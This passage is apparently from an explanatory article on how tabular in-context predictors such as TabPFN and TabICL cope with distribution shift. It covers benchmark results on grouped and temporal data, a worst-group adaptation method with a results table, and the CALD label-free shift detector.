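The drop in rank on grouped data does not depend on table size, as it was still 5.6 places among tables with at most 100,000 rows. The ranking of individual methods on these 18 datasets is uncertain because only 18 of the 351 pairs of methods differed significantly.

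Part of the loss may come from how the benchmark prepares the data. If each row has its own label, as with patients from several hospitals, BeyondArena deletes the column that identifies the group. If all rows in a group share a label, it replaces that column with up to 50 summary columns. These steps helped most models on average, but TabPFN-2.6 did considerably better without them. *Beyond IID* acknowledges that its results on grouped data are biased against that model.

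The conventional models also used information that the in-context predictors lacked. The researchers tuned them by repeatedly holding out whole groups of training rows, which favors settings that work on unfamiliar groups. In a smaller test on temporal and grouped data, holding out random rows instead made linear models and LightGBM clearly worse. The in-context predictors received all the support rows at once, often without a column showing which group each row came from. Lin and colleagues proved that a predictor cannot, in general, identify the stable features from such a mixture.

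A random split would have hidden much of this. When the researchers split two of the grouped datasets at random, almost every model made no errors on one of them. The models' ranking also changed considerably on both datasets, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.49 between the random and grouped splits.

Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, is the first institution listed on the BeyondArena paper, and some of the paper's authors also developed TabPFN, TabICLv2 or RealMLP. They disclose this, and the finding that in-context predictors do poorly on grouped data goes against the company's interest. BeyondArena does not report a shift gap for each model, so it shows which models do relatively well on new groups but not how much accuracy each one loses there.

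### Why these benchmarks cannot isolate the generator

These benchmarks can show whether a trained model fails in use, on what kind of split and by how much, but not which part of its synthetic data generator caused the failure, because the models also differ in architecture, size, amount of training and the rest of their training data.

On large tables, how consistently a model improved with additional rows didn't correspond to whether its generator included shift. TabPFN-3.5, whose generator includes tables with new groups in the query rows, made better use of additional rows than TabPFN-3, but its network also changed, so the new tables may not explain the difference. Kumo Tabular also improved consistently, although its generator removes any difference between early and late rows by shuffling them. TabPFN-3 improved less consistently, even though its generator includes both drift and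 out-of-distribution tasks. Rubachev and colleagues leave the cause open, and they found differences even among the three sizes of Kumo Tabular, with no consistent advantage for the larger ones.

BeyondArena can't answer the question either. Its main comparison predates TabPFN-3.5, and TabPFN-3 appears only in additional analyses. The analysis by split type uses whichever in-context predictor did best on each dataset, so it does not show whether TabPFN-3's temporal training helped on temporal data.

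In a controlled test, researchers would train one architecture several times, with and without shift in the generator, as in the O'Prior ablation but with more training. They would then score the networks on TableShift and on BeyondArena's grouped and temporal data. They would need both ordinary and shifted test rows to tell a general improvement from a gain in robustness.

### Adapting a finished predictor

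An alternative to changing the generator is to adapt the pretrained network to each new table. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) does this while leaving the network almost unchanged. It addresses subpopulation shift, in which the same groups occur in training and use but in different proportions.

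The first demonstration of the problem is a simulation with four groups. Two groups each make up 45 per cent of the support rows and the other two make up 5 per cent each, but all four are equally common in the test data. TabPFN-3's accuracy averaged about 66 per cent across the groups but was only about 31 per cent on the worst group.

Their method uses the last step of TabPFN-3, in which the network compares the query row with every support row. The probability of a label y is the total weight of the support rows that have this label:

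$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp\!\big(k_i^\top (u \odot s(u))\big)$$

Here k_i is a list of numbers that represents support row i, u is a similar list for the query row, and s(u) contains a multiplier for each entry of u. Changing the multipliers changes which support rows count most. Kim and colleagues retrain only the small network that computes s. This network has 8,320 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

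This retraining uses GroupDRO's worst-group objective, with group labels estimated by clustering the rows of each class on TabPFN's internal representations. In the simulation, test rows from the small groups placed a median of 23 per cent of their weight on support rows from their own group before adaptation and 56 per cent after it.

The main test used five real datasets on incomes, bank marketing, credit defaults, online shopping and taxi rides. The label and another yes-or-no attribute define four groups, which count equally in the "average". The table also shows transfers between US states, where the models predict incomes in one state from data on another.

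| Model | Five datasets, average | Five datasets, worst group | State transfers, average | State transfers, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN-3, adapted | 79.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 74.4% | 49.3% | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5, adapted | 79.4% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 71.5% |

Before adaptation, the two versions of TabPFN had almost equally low worst-group accuracy, so Prior Labs' changes between versions hardly helped here. Adaptation raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points in both. This gain came from the training objective, since worst-group accuracy stayed at 47.3 per cent when the researchers retrained the same 8,320 weights to minimise the average loss. This comparison changes only the training objective, a control that comparisons between finished models lack.

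Some or all of the gain may come from predicting the rarer label more often, rather than from relying less on misleading columns. This can raise worst-group accuracy because the groups are partly defined by the label. Suppose 30 per cent of one type of customer accept a bank's offer. Predicting that all of them will refuse gives the highest ordinary accuracy, but it is wrong for everyone who accepts. Comparing the adapted model with an unadapted TabPFN that uses a lower threshold for the rarer label would show how much of the gain comes from the change in predictions.

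The method also lowered worst-group accuracy in some cases. With support rows from Massachusetts, TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0 to 70.9 per cent within the state and from 71.9 to 66.4 per cent when predicting for Michigan. It was already relatively high in these cases without the method. A user without group labels could not directly detect such a loss.

### Detecting harmful shift without labels

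Another option is to keep using the model but raise an alarm when it has probably become unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues built such a detector, called CALD, for TabPFN and TabICL. It needs labelled rows from the original population but none from the new one:

1. Set aside some labelled rows from the original population as an anchor.
2. Collect a batch of new, unlabelled rows and record the model's predictions for them.
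3. Retrain the last part of the network for 50 steps. Reward it for predicting the anchor labels correctly and for changing its predictions on the new batch.
4. Measure the final loss on the anchor.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 50 batches known to come from the original population. Raise an alarm if the loss for the new batch is lower than about 95 per cent of these reference losses.

If the new rows resemble the anchor, changing the predictions for them also worsens the predictions for the anchor, so the loss stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network can change its predictions there and still fit the anchor well, so an unusually low loss is a sign of shift.

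Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on the 14 datasets on which Drift-Resilient TabPFN had done slightly worse than ordinary TabPFN. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, as it did on seven datasets. With TabICL, CALD detected at least 99 per cent of the shifted batches on six of these and 71 per cent on the seventh, the heart disease data. With TabPFN, it detected only 46 per cent on Waterbirds and 19 per cent on a set of tissue images. The researchers suspect that the part of TabPFN they retrained is too small to capture such differences.

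CALD often raised false alarms on some harmless shifts. In the hospital readmission data, accuracy rose by 2.3 points under the shift, but CALD raised an alarm for at least 92 per cent of batches. It also raised an alarm for almost every batch of the bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the limit for a harmful shift. Many of the 15 competing detectors had worse false-alarm rates, and several detected harmful shifts mainly because they raised an alarm for nearly every shift.

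The false-alarm rate on batches from the original population is guaranteed to be at most 7 per cent with 50 reference batches, but only if all settings are fixed in advance. For the main results, the researchers chose one setting using data they knew to be shifted, so the guarantee does not cover those results. A fixed setting gave similar detection rates on average. The proof that shift lowers the anchor loss covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

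CALD also depends on the shift being visible in the features. The reversed shortcut in Waterbirds is visible because it produces combinations of bird and background that are absent from the support rows. Nguyen and colleagues exclude pure concept shift, which does not change the distribution of the features. The end of the bank's campaign could be such a shift. If the mix of debts and branches stayed the same, new loan applications would look like last year's, and the bank could discover the change only after enough borrowers had repaid or defaulted.
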